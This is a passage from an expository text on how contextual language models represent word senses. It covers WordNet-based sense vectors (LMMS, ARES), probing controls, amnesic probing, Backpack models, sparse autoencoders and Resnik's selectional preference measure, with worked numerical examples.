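Where there is a real choice, a correct answer depends on both the model and WordNet. In the "mouse" example, the model placed this use of the word near rats and squirrels, but WordNet supplied the fact that one sense of "mouse" is a rodent. A correct answer is therefore evidence that the model groups animals much as WordNet does. It is weaker evidence that the model learned this sense, since no use of the sense went into its vector. A control that shuffles the hypernyms before filling the gaps would show how far the score depends on WordNet's groupings.

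In *LMMS Reloaded*, a follow-up to the 2019 paper, Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados (2021) leave out inferred vectors as possible "confounders" when they compare the layers of different models. For this comparison, they use 14,645 labelled words from another corpus, MASC, and keep only sentences whose senses all occur in SemCor. On the full test sets, comparisons between models are also safer than the absolute scores, since every model gets the same help from WordNet.

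### Vectors from definitions

Every WordNet sense has a gloss, so Loureiro and Jorge also use BERT to turn glosses into vectors. For each word, they write a short text containing the word, all the words in its synset and the gloss. The text for the verb "race" is roughly "race - run, race - compete in a race", and the text for its synonym "run" begins with "run" instead. The gloss vector is the average of BERT's vectors for all the tokens in the text. It needs no labelled examples, and it differs even between synonyms, so it distinguishes senses that averaging left with identical vectors.

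They scale both vectors to length 1 and join them end to end, which turns two lists of 1,024 numbers into one of 2,048. To compare a new use with the result, they repeat its vector e twice. If c is the scaled centroid or inferred vector and g the scaled gloss vector, the cosine is:

cos([c, g], [e, e]) = (c · e + g · e) / (√2 × √2 ‖e‖) = ½ (cos(c, e) + cos(g, e))

The joined vector gives equal weight to a sense's similarity to past uses and its similarity to the definition. Joining the two vectors raises F1 from 73.8 to 75.4, while averaging them into one vector of the original length gives 75.0.

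Glosses alone score 58.7, about six points below the most-frequent-sense baseline. Although this score is low, it is cleaner evidence about the model than the inferred vectors provide, because it uses neither labels nor hypernyms. The score is probably low partly because a gloss vector averages the words of a definition, whereas e represents one word in running text. Even a correct match may not require much understanding. For example, the gloss for the lender contains "deposits", "money" and "lending", which are also common in sentences about banks.

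ELMo scored lower with the complete method, which also includes the fastText vectors described below, than with centroids and the fallback (66.2 compared with 67.9). Loureiro and Jorge conclude that a model's own vectors have to reach a certain quality before inferred vectors are more useful than falling back on a word's most common sense.

### Labelling more text automatically

Real examples would reduce the dependence on inference, and they are easy to find for words with a single sense, which make up most of WordNet. Loureiro and Camacho-Collados ran a part-of-speech tagger over 53 GB of web text and Wikipedia. If a word had only one WordNet sense for its part of speech, like the noun "keypad", they labelled it with that sense. This assumes that WordNet lists every meaning the text uses, so they filtered out names such as the film title *Inception*, which doesn't have the meaning of the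 noun "inception".

The new data cover 98,494 senses. Together with SemCor, they raise coverage to 56.7% and the share of unique vectors from 22% to 68%. F1 on the standard tests improves only slightly, from 74.0 to 74.5, and one example per sense is enough for this gain. Two other automatically labelled corpora, which mostly add examples of senses that SemCor already has, lower the score to 71.9 and 67.9.

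The small gain is understandable, because none of the new labels belongs to an ambiguous word. SemCor still covers only 26.2% of the senses of ambiguous words. The new examples can help those words only indirectly, for instance when real uses of "hamster" improve the average that an unlabelled rodent sense receives. The method starts from more real examples but still depends on WordNet's links.

The data make a bigger difference when researchers compare senses directly. In *LMMS Reloaded*, Loureiro and colleagues correlated the similarity of BERT's synset vectors with people's ratings of 377 pairs of noun senses. Adding the single-sense words raised the correlation from 72.1 to 77.8 (on a scale where 100 is perfect). On a subset of 297 pairs whose senses all have labelled examples, the correlation was 83.1, so inferred vectors seem to match human judgement less well than observed ones. LessLex,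 a set of static sense vectors built with the multilingual lexical network BabelNet, reached 82.5 on the full set, so a high correlation doesn't require a contextual model.

Scarlini and colleagues also look for sentences that contain ambiguous words. Their system, ARES, collects the uses of a word in Wikipedia and sorts BERT's vectors for them into as many clusters as the word has senses. It then takes the five most frequent content words from each cluster's sentences and passes them to UKB, a program that ranks senses by how closely WordNet's links connect them to those words. The top-ranked sense labels the whole cluster. ARES also uses SyntagNet, a list of about 88,000 pairs of senses that often occur together. One pair links "guitar" with playing an instrument, so "play" gets its musical sense wherever the two words are within three words of each other.

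This produces example sentences for 77,195 synsets, about 65% of WordNet, including 56,022 that have no examples in SemCor. ARES averages the vectors from these sentences with the gloss vector and joins the result to the SemCor centroid. If there is no centroid, ARES uses the gloss vector in its place.

| Source of the vectors | F1 |
|---|---|
| SemCor | 69.2 |
| Automatically labelled sentences | 71.1 |
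| SemCor and glosses | 75.7 |
| SemCor and automatically labelled sentences | 77.1 |
| All three | 77.9 |

The complete version scores 2.5 points more than LMMS. It still relies on WordNet, but only to label the clusters. UKB uses the network to decide which sense a cluster represents, and SyntagNet's pairs consist of WordNet senses. The vectors come from sentences that contain the word or one of its synonyms, so the vector for "mouse" is no longer built from the vectors for rats and squirrels. If UKB picks the wrong label, the sense gets a vector for a different meaning.

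On the 1,139 instances whose sense is missing from SemCor, ARES scores 65.2 and LMMS 61.6. About 450 of these instances should be single-sense words, which any system gets right, so the scores overstate how well both systems tell senses apart. On the remaining 690 or so, ARES is right about 42% of the time and LMMS about 37%. Senses without hand-labelled examples remain hard to identify even with 13 million automatic labels.

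### Matching against the whole inventory

All these scores also depend on the list of candidate senses, which comes from the word's lemma and part of speech and never has more than 59 entries. Loureiro and Jorge removed the list and compared each use of a word with every sense in WordNet.

| Sense vectors (BERT) | F1 with candidate list | F1 against all senses |
|---|---|---|
| Centroids and inferred vectors | 73.8 | 42.7 |
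| Glosses only | 58.7 | 6.1 |
| Both joined | 75.4 | 35.1 |
| Both joined, plus fastText | 75.4 | 66.0 |

The best sense vectors lose 40 points without the list of candidate senses. Adding fastText vectors restores most of the loss. These are static word vectors built partly from fragments of spelling, so "bank" and "banks" have similar ones. Loureiro and Jorge attach the lemma's fastText vector to each sense vector, and the fastText vector of the word in the sentence to its contextual embedding. The 300 extra numbers give information about which word is in the sentence. They are the same for every sense of "bank", so they can't help to choose between the lender and the riverside, and the score with the candidate list stays at 75.4.

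Most of the 40 points thus reflect uncertainty about the word rather than confusion between its meanings. An ordinary score excludes the difficulty of identifying the word, because a dictionary lookup has already cut some 207,000 senses to about six on average. An F1 of 75 therefore shows that the vector is good at choosing from a short list, but not that it can identify the concept without one.

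The part of speech contributes too. Even with fastText, 29% of verbs matched a sense from another part of speech, usually an adjective, compared with 3% of nouns.

A better choice of layers recovers much of the missing information from the model itself. In *LMMS Reloaded*, Loureiro and colleagues tested 14 models from four families and replaced the usual sum of the last four layers with a weighted sum of all layers. If s(l) is the F1 of layer l, written as a fraction, its weight is:

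w(l) = exp(s(l) / t) / Σ exp(s(k) / t)

The sum runs over all layers k, and the temperature t controls how much more weight the best layers get. The recommended value for ordinary disambiguation is t = 0.005. A layer that scores 0.75 then gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of one that scores 0.74. The value used for matching against the whole inventory is t = 0.1, which lowers that ratio to about 1.1 and gives much more influence to the lower layers, which keep more information about the word itself.

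For the larger BERT, without glosses or extra data, the new weights raised whole-inventory F1 from 52.5 to 60.0 but ordinary F1 only from 74.0 to 74.2. (The later papers report about 52 for the original vectors, rather than the 42.7 reported in 2019.) Ordinary F1 rose more for the larger version of XLNet, a model trained to predict tokens in varying orders. It went from 65.7 to 73.8, so the convention of using the last four layers had greatly understated how well the model separates senses.

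With glosses and the single-sense words added, BERT scores 60.8 against the whole inventory without fastText, and the correct sense is among the five closest 86.7% of the time. The largest version of ALBERT scores highest, at 62.9, slightly ahead of ARES at 61.4. In an ordinary test, which supplies a list of candidate senses, the new vectors score almost the same as those of 2019 (75.2 for BERT), so nearly all of the improvement shows up only against the whole inventory.

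### Names and verbs matched to concepts

Matching against the whole inventory also shows which concepts a model's vectors resemble when the answer isn't restricted to a list of candidates. Loureiro and Jorge match "played" in three sentences of the form "X played Y in Z". In "Marlon Brando played Corleone in Godfather", the closest sense is acting a role. In a sentence about Serena Williams, Kerber and Wimbledon, it is taking part in a sport, and in one about David Bowie, "Warszawa" and Tokyo, it is performing at a location. Only the names change, so they must cause the difference. Most of the names never occur in SemCor, so the model must have learned their associations in pretraining.

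Loureiro and Jorge take this as a sign that world knowledge helps disambiguation. The examples show that names can move a verb's vector toward the right sense. For this, the model may only need to have learned that "Williams" and "Wimbledon" appear in texts about tennis, not who played whom. Some of the other matches support this narrower reading. In the Brando sentence, the preposition "in" is closest to "movie", while "Godfather", the film's title, is closest to "location". The topic of film has evidently influenced the sentence's word vectors without being tied to the right word. "Warszawa", a piece of music by Bowie, matches "Poland" rather than a musical sense.

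"Marlon" and "Brando" both match "person", but this is less informative than it seems. SemCor's annotators labelled proper names with the senses "person", "group" and "location", so the vectors for those senses partly represent what names look like in a sentence. *Probing Commonsense Knowledge in Pre-trained Language Models with Sense-level Precision* (Loureiro and Jorge, 2022) gives a more specific example, in which "Marlon Brando" maps to "actor". This match would be better evidence of knowledge about Brando if it also appeared in sentences that don't mention acting. We can't tell how often such matches succeed from three chosen sentences and a single name.

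The 2019 paper also uses sense vectors to measure gender associations. The score of a sense is its cosine with "man" minus its cosine with "woman", so "doctor" as a physician can be compared with "doctor" as the holder of a PhD. If an occupation has no labelled uses, its inferred vector is an average of the vectors of related occupations, so the score measures their gender associations instead of its own.

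## Whether a readable sense is one the model uses

When a centroid probe labels "bank" correctly, this shows that the word's sense can be decoded from the vector. Researchers often want to conclude more. They may want to conclude that the model itself distinguishes the senses, meaning that training led it to treat the financial uses of "bank" alike and to separate them from the riverside ones. Otherwise, the vector may only contain traces of context words such as "mortgage" or "canoe", which the probe has learned to sort. Researchers may also want to conclude that the model's predictions depend on the distinction, so that removing it would change which words the model predicts next.

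*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar progression in research on language models generally. A probe can show whether a model encodes a property, but testing whether a component causes a behaviour requires changing that component.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is trained on labels, so its score partly reflects what it learned from them. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure this part with a control task, which keeps the words and the set of labels but assigns the labels arbitrarily. In one experiment, the real task is to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they draw a random tag for each word form and use it for every occurrence, so "bank" might always have tag 17. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising each word and memorising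 its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe (on ELMo's first layer) | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally good at the real task, but the network with 1,000 hidden units learns arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones. Its accuracy of 97.3 on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's vectors are organised by part of speech. Judging layers by selectivity rather than accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that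 the word is easier to identify from the first layer, and a probe can often guess the part of speech from the word's identity.

Low selectivity leaves open whether the vectors contain the property, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions whether the control score measures only the probe. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on a control task of this kind. By that measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The control task depends on word identity, which a model's vectors contain, so the score may depend on the vectors as well as the probe. If it depended on the probe alone, the probe should reach the same score with any vectors.

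This control doesn't carry over directly to word senses, because it gives every "bank" the same label, and a sense probe has to separate uses of the same word. One alternative is to shuffle the real sense labels among the uses of each word. The centroid method has no parameters to train, but it still learns from labels, since they decide which vectors go into which average. Take the four invented uses of "bank" from the earlier example, with the riverside vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) and the financial vectors (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.6). The correct labels give the centroids (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). Now suppose the shuffle exchanges the labels of the second and third uses:

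"riverside" = ((0.9, 0.1) + (0.2, 0.8)) / 2 = (0.55, 0.45)

"financial" = ((0.7, 0.3) + (0.4, 0.6)) / 2 = (0.55, 0.45)

The centroids are identical, so the probe can only perform at chance. If it scored 90% with the correct labels and 50% with shuffled ones, its selectivity would be 40 points.

Shuffling the sense labels preserves the number of examples of each sense, so it can reveal when a trained classifier relies mostly on sense frequencies. It can't reveal when a probe sorts uses by their neighbouring words, because it breaks the link between the labels and those words as well as the link between the labels and the senses. A stricter control would use arbitrary labels that follow a pattern in the context. For example, the label of each "bank" could depend on whether the next word begins with a letter from the first half of the alphabet. If a centroid probe predicted these labels as well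 as it predicted senses, a high score on senses would be weak evidence that it detects meaning.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines two controls in a study of reasoning steps. One gives every state at the same position in a chain of reasoning the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels within each position. A study of word senses could use the same controls with words in place of positions.

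### Baselines for the rival explanations

A high score may come from sense frequencies, the topic of the sentence or the identity of the word. The most-frequent-sense baseline shows how much sense frequencies alone can explain. If a centroid probe beats that baseline without the fallback, the vectors must contain information about the individual use of the word.

To check whether a probe relies on topic, researchers can compare it with a baseline that averages the static vectors of the words in the sentence. On CoarseWSD-20, this baseline was nearly as accurate as the centroid probe. Even if a probe clearly beat the baseline, that wouldn't prove that the contextual vector represents meaning, because contextual vectors also reflect word order and grammar, which averaging discards.

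Word identity affects comparisons between words, though it can't help a probe choose among the senses of one word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* compared neuron activations in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. On average, activations were more similar for two uses of one word with different meanings (mean cosine 0.117 in the largest model) than for two synonyms with the same meaning (0.076). High similarity between two vectors may therefore mean only that they belong to the same word.

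An untrained network with the same architecture shows how high a score word identity and traces of neighbouring words can produce without any pretraining. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, include this baseline in a test that changes the model slightly and observes how far the change spreads. They fine-tune a masked model on a single sentence, such as "He is eating an apple", until it prefers the invented word "glam" to "apple" there. They then measure how much the preference has shifted in another sentence that contained "apple". If p is the model's probability before the change and p′ the probability after it:

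transfer = log [ (p′(glam) / p′(apple)) / (p(glam) / p(apple)) ]

Suppose the odds of "glam" against "apple" rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 in another sentence about fruit, but only to 1 in 500 in a sentence about computers. The transfer is log 100 ≈ 4.6 for the fruit sentence and log 2 ≈ 0.7 for the computer sentence, so the model has learned more about the fruit sense of "apple" than about the word in general.

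Rozner and Shain did this with 100 sentences for each word in CoarseWSD-20, split equally among its senses. The table gives the probability that two uses with the same sense show more transfer than two uses with different senses (0.5 is chance). The last column gives the same measure for the cosine similarity of the vectors at the best-performing layer.

| Model | Transfer, trained | Transfer, untrained | Cosine, trained |
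|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, base | 0.829 | 0.556 | 0.755 |
| ModernBERT, large | 0.871 | 0.553 | 0.801 |
| RoBERTa, base | 0.811 | 0.502 | 0.798 |
| RoBERTa, large | 0.845 | 0.515 | 0.889 |
| GPT-BERT | 0.692 | 0.563 | 0.713 |

The untrained networks are close to chance, so the pattern comes from pretraining. This is good evidence that the models compute a distinction between the senses, because the fine-tuning used no sense labels and how far the change spread depended on the models. The models could still be partly distinguishing topics, since sentences about fruit resemble each other in many ways. The senses are also coarse, and the experiment doesn't show whether the models distinguish WordNet's finer ones.

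### Removing information and watching the predictions

To find out whether predictions depend on a piece of information, researchers can remove it and let the model continue. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this with BERT. They train a linear classifier to predict a property from the vectors, then remove the direction w that the classifier relies on. For a single direction, the new vector is:

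h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

For the two correct centroids of "bank", (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), w could be their difference, (0.5, −0.5). The formula then turns both centroids into (0.5, 0.5). In real vectors, other directions may contain the same information, so Elazar and colleagues train a new classifier on the altered vectors and repeat the process until a classifier does little better than always guessing the most common label. They then pass the altered vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words.

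Removing any directions from a vector damages it, so the experiment includes a control that removes the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy afterwards | Same number of random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
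| Parts of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Types of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing part-of-speech information harms BERT's predictions much more than the random control does, so the predictions depend on that information. The result for grammatical relations is weaker evidence, because removing 738 random directions is nearly as harmful. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information doesn't hurt the predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removing the property.

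BERT could see the words it was predicting in this experiment, which explains the 94% accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, its accuracy was about 58% before they removed any information. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. So a model may use information in one setting and hardly use it in another.

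None of the six properties is a word sense. Testing senses this way would need a separate set of directions for each word, and the direction that separates riverside from financial uses of "bank" also separates sentences about nature from sentences about money. If removing it made predictions worse, the loss of topic information could be the reason. A control used by Elazar and colleagues would help here. They give the model the correct label for the removed property, retrain only the part that predicts words, and check whether accuracy recovers. If supplying just the WordNet sense of "bank" restored the predictions, the loss of the sense would be enough to explain the damage.

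### Interventions on ambiguous words

Two experiments from 2026 intervene on ambiguous words. Scott and colleagues paired sentences such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money", and replaced the whole vector of "bank" at one layer with its vector from the other sentence. They then ran the remaining layers and counted how many of the ten most likely next words matched those of the other sentence. For homonyms in Llama-3.2-3B, about 30% matched after a swap in the early layers, about 75% in the middle layers and 95% in the late layers. GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern.

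The figure for late layers is weak evidence that the model uses the sense, because a left-to-right model computes the next word from this same vector. A swap just before the output will therefore transfer the prediction, whatever the vector contains. The middle layers are more informative, because the model could still draw on the original sentence in the many layers that follow. But the swap transfers everything in the vector, including traces of "steep" and "local". In many pairs it also transfers the part of speech, as with "broke her arm" and "decided to arm the guards". The experiment therefore shows that predictions depend on the vector, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the sense.

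*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* comes closer to isolating it. The researchers took pairs of clearly different senses from SemCor and looked for neurons in GPT-2 whose activation differed by more than two standard deviations between the two senses. Fewer than 1% of neurons met this threshold. They then fixed selected neurons at their average activations, which removes whatever those neurons contribute to telling the senses apart. The table gives the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, over 53 words. Each group contained 142 neurons.

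| Neurons fixed at their average | Sentences with sense A | Sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| More active for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| More active for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Similar for both senses | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Chosen at random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result for sense B is what we would expect if GPT-2 used these neurons to handle that sense. The result for sense A is less convincing, because random neurons changed the perplexity even more, though in the opposite direction. The paper also reports that the overall effects on the model's predictions are small. Fixing sense-selective neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as fixing the control groups in models of up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times in models of 12 to 13 billion.

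Some intervention methods can also produce effects where there should be none. Distributed alignment search trains a direction to have a chosen effect on the output. Rozner and Shain cite earlier work in which this method had substantial effects even in networks with random weights. An intervention that uses sense labels therefore needs a baseline from an untrained network as much as a probe does.

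### Backpack models

Interventions are easier to interpret if the model has separable parts by design. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, built such a model. It stores sixteen fixed vectors for every word in its vocabulary, and they call these "sense vectors". A Transformer reads the text and only chooses weights. The vector that predicts the next word is a weighted sum of the stored vectors of all the words so far:

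o(i) = Σ over words j and components k of a(k,i,j) · C(j,k)

C(j,k) is the k-th stored vector of word j, and a(k,i,j) is its weight at position i. The model's score for each possible next word is a linear function of o(i), so each stored vector adds separately to it. If one vector adds 0.7 to the score of "he" relative to "she", removing it divides the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" by e^0.7 ≈ 2.

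Hewitt and colleagues noticed that the tenth vector of words such as "nurse" and "CEO" favoured a stereotypical pronoun. To measure this bias, they took the probabilities of "he" and "she" after prompts like "My CEO said that" and divided the larger by the smaller, so that 1 means no bias. Removing the tenth vector lowered the average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and tuning the amount removed for each profession lowered it to 2.16. In an ordinary Transformer, removing an estimated gender direction from the profession's starting vector lowered the ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72.

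This is unusually clear evidence that predictions depend on an identifiable part of a word's representation, but, as Hewitt and colleagues emphasise, it isn't evidence about word senses. The vectors of "science" raise the probability of words like "fiction", "replication" and "settled", which reflect common phrases and associations rather than separate dictionary meanings. Every word has sixteen vectors, however many senses it has. The model also needs 170 million parameters to predict text as well as a 124-million-parameter Transformer, and it scores lower on a test of English grammar (76.3 against the Transformer's 81.9).

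### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find separable parts in models that weren't designed to have them. An autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's vector x as a sum of features:

x ≈ x₀ + Σ f(i) · d(i)

Here x₀ is a constant vector, d(i) is a fixed direction and f(i) is the strength of feature i. Training penalises large totals of f, so most strengths are zero. The autoencoder has many more features than the vector has numbers, typically 24,576 for GPT-2's 768. Researchers hope that each feature then has one meaning, so "bank" would activate one feature for lenders and another for riversides.

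In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,112 sentence pairs from Word-in-Context. The two sentences in each pair share a word, which has the same meaning in both sentences in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half. They compared the most active feature for the word in each sentence, which should be the same only if the meaning is the same. The table gives the results for publicly available autoencoders.

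| Model | Same feature, same meaning | Same feature, different meaning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% | 52% |

For Pythia and Gemma, the top feature hardly depends on the meaning, and accuracy is close to the 50% expected by chance. For GPT-2, it depends somewhat on the meaning, but most pairs with different meanings still share their top feature. Minegishi and colleagues' own autoencoders for GPT-2 reached at most 67%, and accuracy stopped improving after the list of features reached a certain length. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* reports that 18–36% of the features active for ambiguous words respond similarly to both senses, and that one of them does so for 232 different words.

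The models may distinguish the senses despite these low scores, because the test uses only the strongest feature, which may represent the word itself while weaker features represent its sense. When the top features do differ, they can seem to match the senses. For "space" in a sentence about astronauts, the top feature favours words like "flight" and "gravity", and for the space between someone's teeth it favours "layout" and "occupied". Minegishi and colleagues obtained these lists by converting each feature directly into word scores, which show the words a feature would promote on its own. They didn't remove any features to see whether the model's predictions changed.

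*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) alters features to study relations between words, such as hypernymy, rather than senses. Changing the features that a probe ranked highest had more than ten times the effect of changing random ones. Only Llama 3.1 showed strong effects from both adding and removing the features.

### What decodability shows without an intervention

Defenders of probing can accept these results and still find decodability informative. Elazar and colleagues treat it as a first step. In their view, if a probe performs at chance, the model can't be using the information, so there is no point in removing it. But a chance result can rule out use only for the layer and kind of probe tested.

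Decodability is also enough for some practical purposes. A disambiguation system can use the sense information in a frozen model's vectors whether or not the model itself uses it to predict words.

Claims about learning do not need an intervention either. To show that a model can acquire sense distinctions from unlabelled text, a researcher needs a simple probe, few labels and an untrained network for comparison. The probe should be simple because, as Hewitt and Liang point out, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from vectors that preserve the whole input. The sentence contains enough information for a reader to choose the sense, so such a probe could learn to choose it too. The centroid probe is notable for needing so few labelled examples.

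None of this shows that a model relies on a sense when it predicts words. A probe can find phrase boundaries in BERT, yet removing that information barely changes the model's predictions. An intervention with little effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the information either, because the same information may exist elsewhere in the model. On CoarseWSD-20, a classifier that used only the GPT-2 neurons with little individual sensitivity to sense still chose the right sense 83.6% of the time, compared with 88.3% for all neurons. Removing the most selective neurons therefore leaves much of the information in place, which may be one reason the effects on predictions were so small.

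## Selectional preferences: which arguments a word expects

A reader can work out from the verb in "Mary drank burgundy" that burgundy is a wine here and not a colour. A word's selectional preference is its tendency to take certain kinds of arguments, where an argument is a word that fills a grammatical slot, such as the subject or object of a verb. This preference is a narrower clue to meaning than the topic of the sentence, and the two can conflict. "The winemaker wore burgundy" is partly about wine, but the object of "wore" has to be the colour. Researchers can therefore use selectional preferences to test for something more specific than the mixture of topic and meaning that a centroid probe can rely on.

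### From strict rules to preferences

Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor proposed in 1963 that a verb's dictionary entry should state conditions on its arguments. "Drink", for example, would require an object with the feature +LIQUID. The colour sense of "burgundy" lacks this feature, so in "drink burgundy" the word can only mean the wine. A combination that breaks one of these selection restrictions has no acceptable reading.

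Ordinary sentences often break such rules. People say that acid eats metal, although acid isn't an animal and metal isn't food. A rule that requires "eat" to have food as its object would also reject "You can't eat money", which is true and sensible. In 1975, the British computer scientist Yorick Wilks set out preference semantics, which treats these conditions as preferences rather than requirements. A program compares the possible readings of a sentence and keeps the one that satisfies the most preferences. "Drink", for example, prefers an animate subject and a liquid object. Wilks's best-known example, "My car drinks gasoline", satisfies only the second preference, but the program accepts it because no other reading does better.

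Wilks wrote the preferences by hand. Resnik, in *Selectional Preference and Sense Disambiguation* (1997), points out that this becomes impractical when a subject area is too large or too rich for anyone to specify the features accurately. Estimating preferences from text avoids this work and shows how strong each preference is, which matters because "drink" restricts its object far more than "see" does.

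### Resnik's measure

Resnik takes his classes from WordNet, where each synset also stands for everything below it in the hierarchy. Let P(c) be the probability that the object of any verb belongs to class c, and P(c|v) the probability that the object of the verb v does. The strength of the verb's preference is:

S(v) = Σ P(c|v) log₂ [P(c|v) / P(c)]

The sum runs over all classes. It measures, in bits, how much information the verb gives about the class of its object, and it is zero if the verb makes no difference. The association between a verb and one class is that class's term divided by the total:

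A(v,c) = P(c|v) log₂ [P(c|v) / P(c)] / S(v)

Suppose there are only three classes, with these invented probabilities for "eat":

| Class | P(c) | P(c\|eat) | Term in the sum | A(eat, c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 × log₂ 4 = 1.6 | 1.33 |
| person | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 × log₂ 0.25 = −0.2 | −0.17 |
| artifact | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 × log₂ 0.25 = −0.2 | −0.17 |

The strength S(eat) is 1.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2 bits. The association with food is greater than 1 because the other two terms are negative.

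To choose a sense for an ambiguous object, Resnik scores each sense by the verb's highest association with any class above that sense. A "nut" can be a food, a metal fastener or an eccentric person. After "eat", these senses score 1.33, −0.17 and −0.17, so the method chooses the food. In the version of WordNet that Resnik used, "letter" had three senses (a written message, a school sports award and a character of the alphabet) and belonged to 19 classes. Of these classes, "writing" was the most strongly associated with "write". It is above only the first sense, so the method chose the message.

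The method needs no sense labels. When it finds "drink coffee" in a text, it doesn't know which sense of "coffee" is meant, so it divides the observation equally among all the classes that contain the word:

count(v,c) = Σ over words w in c of count(v,w) / (number of classes containing w)

"Coffee" belonged to 13 classes and "wine" to 16. One use of each after "drink" therefore adds 1/13 ≈ 0.077 to every class of "coffee" and 1/16 ≈ 0.063 to every class of "wine". Classes that contain both words, such as "beverage", get a total of 0.139. Over many verbs and objects, the classes that fit a verb receive contributions from many different words, while the classes of irrelevant senses get small, scattered amounts.

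### How gaps in WordNet distort the measure

These estimates depend on where WordNet's editors placed each concept. Suppose a missing link left half of all foods, say the prepared dishes, under "artifact" in the example above. P(food) would drop to 0.1 and P(artifact) would rise to 0.5. After "eat", the probabilities would be 0.4 for food, 0.5 for artifact and 0.1 for person. The three terms would become 0.8, 0 and −0.2, so the strength of "eat" would fall from 1.2 bits to 0.6, although people still eat the same things. The association with food would stay at 1.33, but the misplaced dishes would have an association of 0, the same as hammers. If a word could mean either such a dish or a tool, "eat" would no longer help decide between the two senses.

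A missing sense causes a different error. If WordNet had no food sense for "nut", every "eat nuts" would add credit to fasteners and eccentrics, and the method would have to choose one of those senses. Even a correct addition to the hierarchy changes the numbers. If an editor inserted a new class between "coffee" and "beverage", the credit from each use of "coffee" would be split among 14 classes instead of 13.

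The measure also gives the same score to everything under the chosen class. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) uses the example of "breathe". If "person" is the best class for its subject, then dentists and dead people get the same score, because WordNet lists both as kinds of person. A finer class might separate them, but it would contain fewer words, so the estimate would rest on less evidence.

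### Disambiguation by preferences alone

Resnik estimated preferences from about 800,000 words of the Brown Corpus and tested them on the part of the corpus with sense labels. For verbs and their objects, he used only the 100 verbs with the strongest preferences. He scored only ambiguous nouns, broke ties at random and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Clue | Random choice | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
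| Verb, for its object | 28.5% | 44.3% |
| Verb, for its subject | 29.1% | 40.8% |
| Noun, for the noun that modifies it | 32.8% | 40.2% |
| Modifying noun, for the noun it modifies ("river" for "bank") | 30.8% | 39.9% |
| Adjective, for its noun | 29.1% | 35.3% |

Preferences beat random choice in every row, but random choice is a weak baseline. McCarthy and Carroll (2003), in *Disambiguating Nouns, Verbs, and Adjectives Using Automatically Acquired Selectional Preferences*, report that always choosing a noun's first sense is right 82.8% of the time on Resnik's verb-object data. That rule needs labelled text to establish which sense is most frequent and so comes first, and Resnik assumed that no such text was available. The best of three preference-based systems reached only 51.4% on the same data, even though Resnik had picked the verbs that should help most.

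McCarthy and Carroll tested preferences on ordinary running text, the Senseval-2 all-words test. They ran a parser over 90 million words of British English and collected the subjects and objects of verbs and the nouns that adjectives modify. For each group of verbs with a shared meaning, such as "sign" and "ratify", their program then chose a set of WordNet classes that together cover every noun sense exactly once. To decide how fine these classes should be, it minimised the description length:

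(k / 2) log |N| − Σ log P(n)

Here k is the number of classes minus one, N is the sample of observed nouns, and the sum runs over the nouns in N. A finer set of classes makes the second part smaller because it predicts the nouns better, but each extra class adds to the first part. The program splits a class only if the text contains enough evidence for the second part to shrink by more than the first part grows.

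It then estimates the probability of a particular sense s below a class c:

P(s|v) = P(c|v) × P(s) / P(c)

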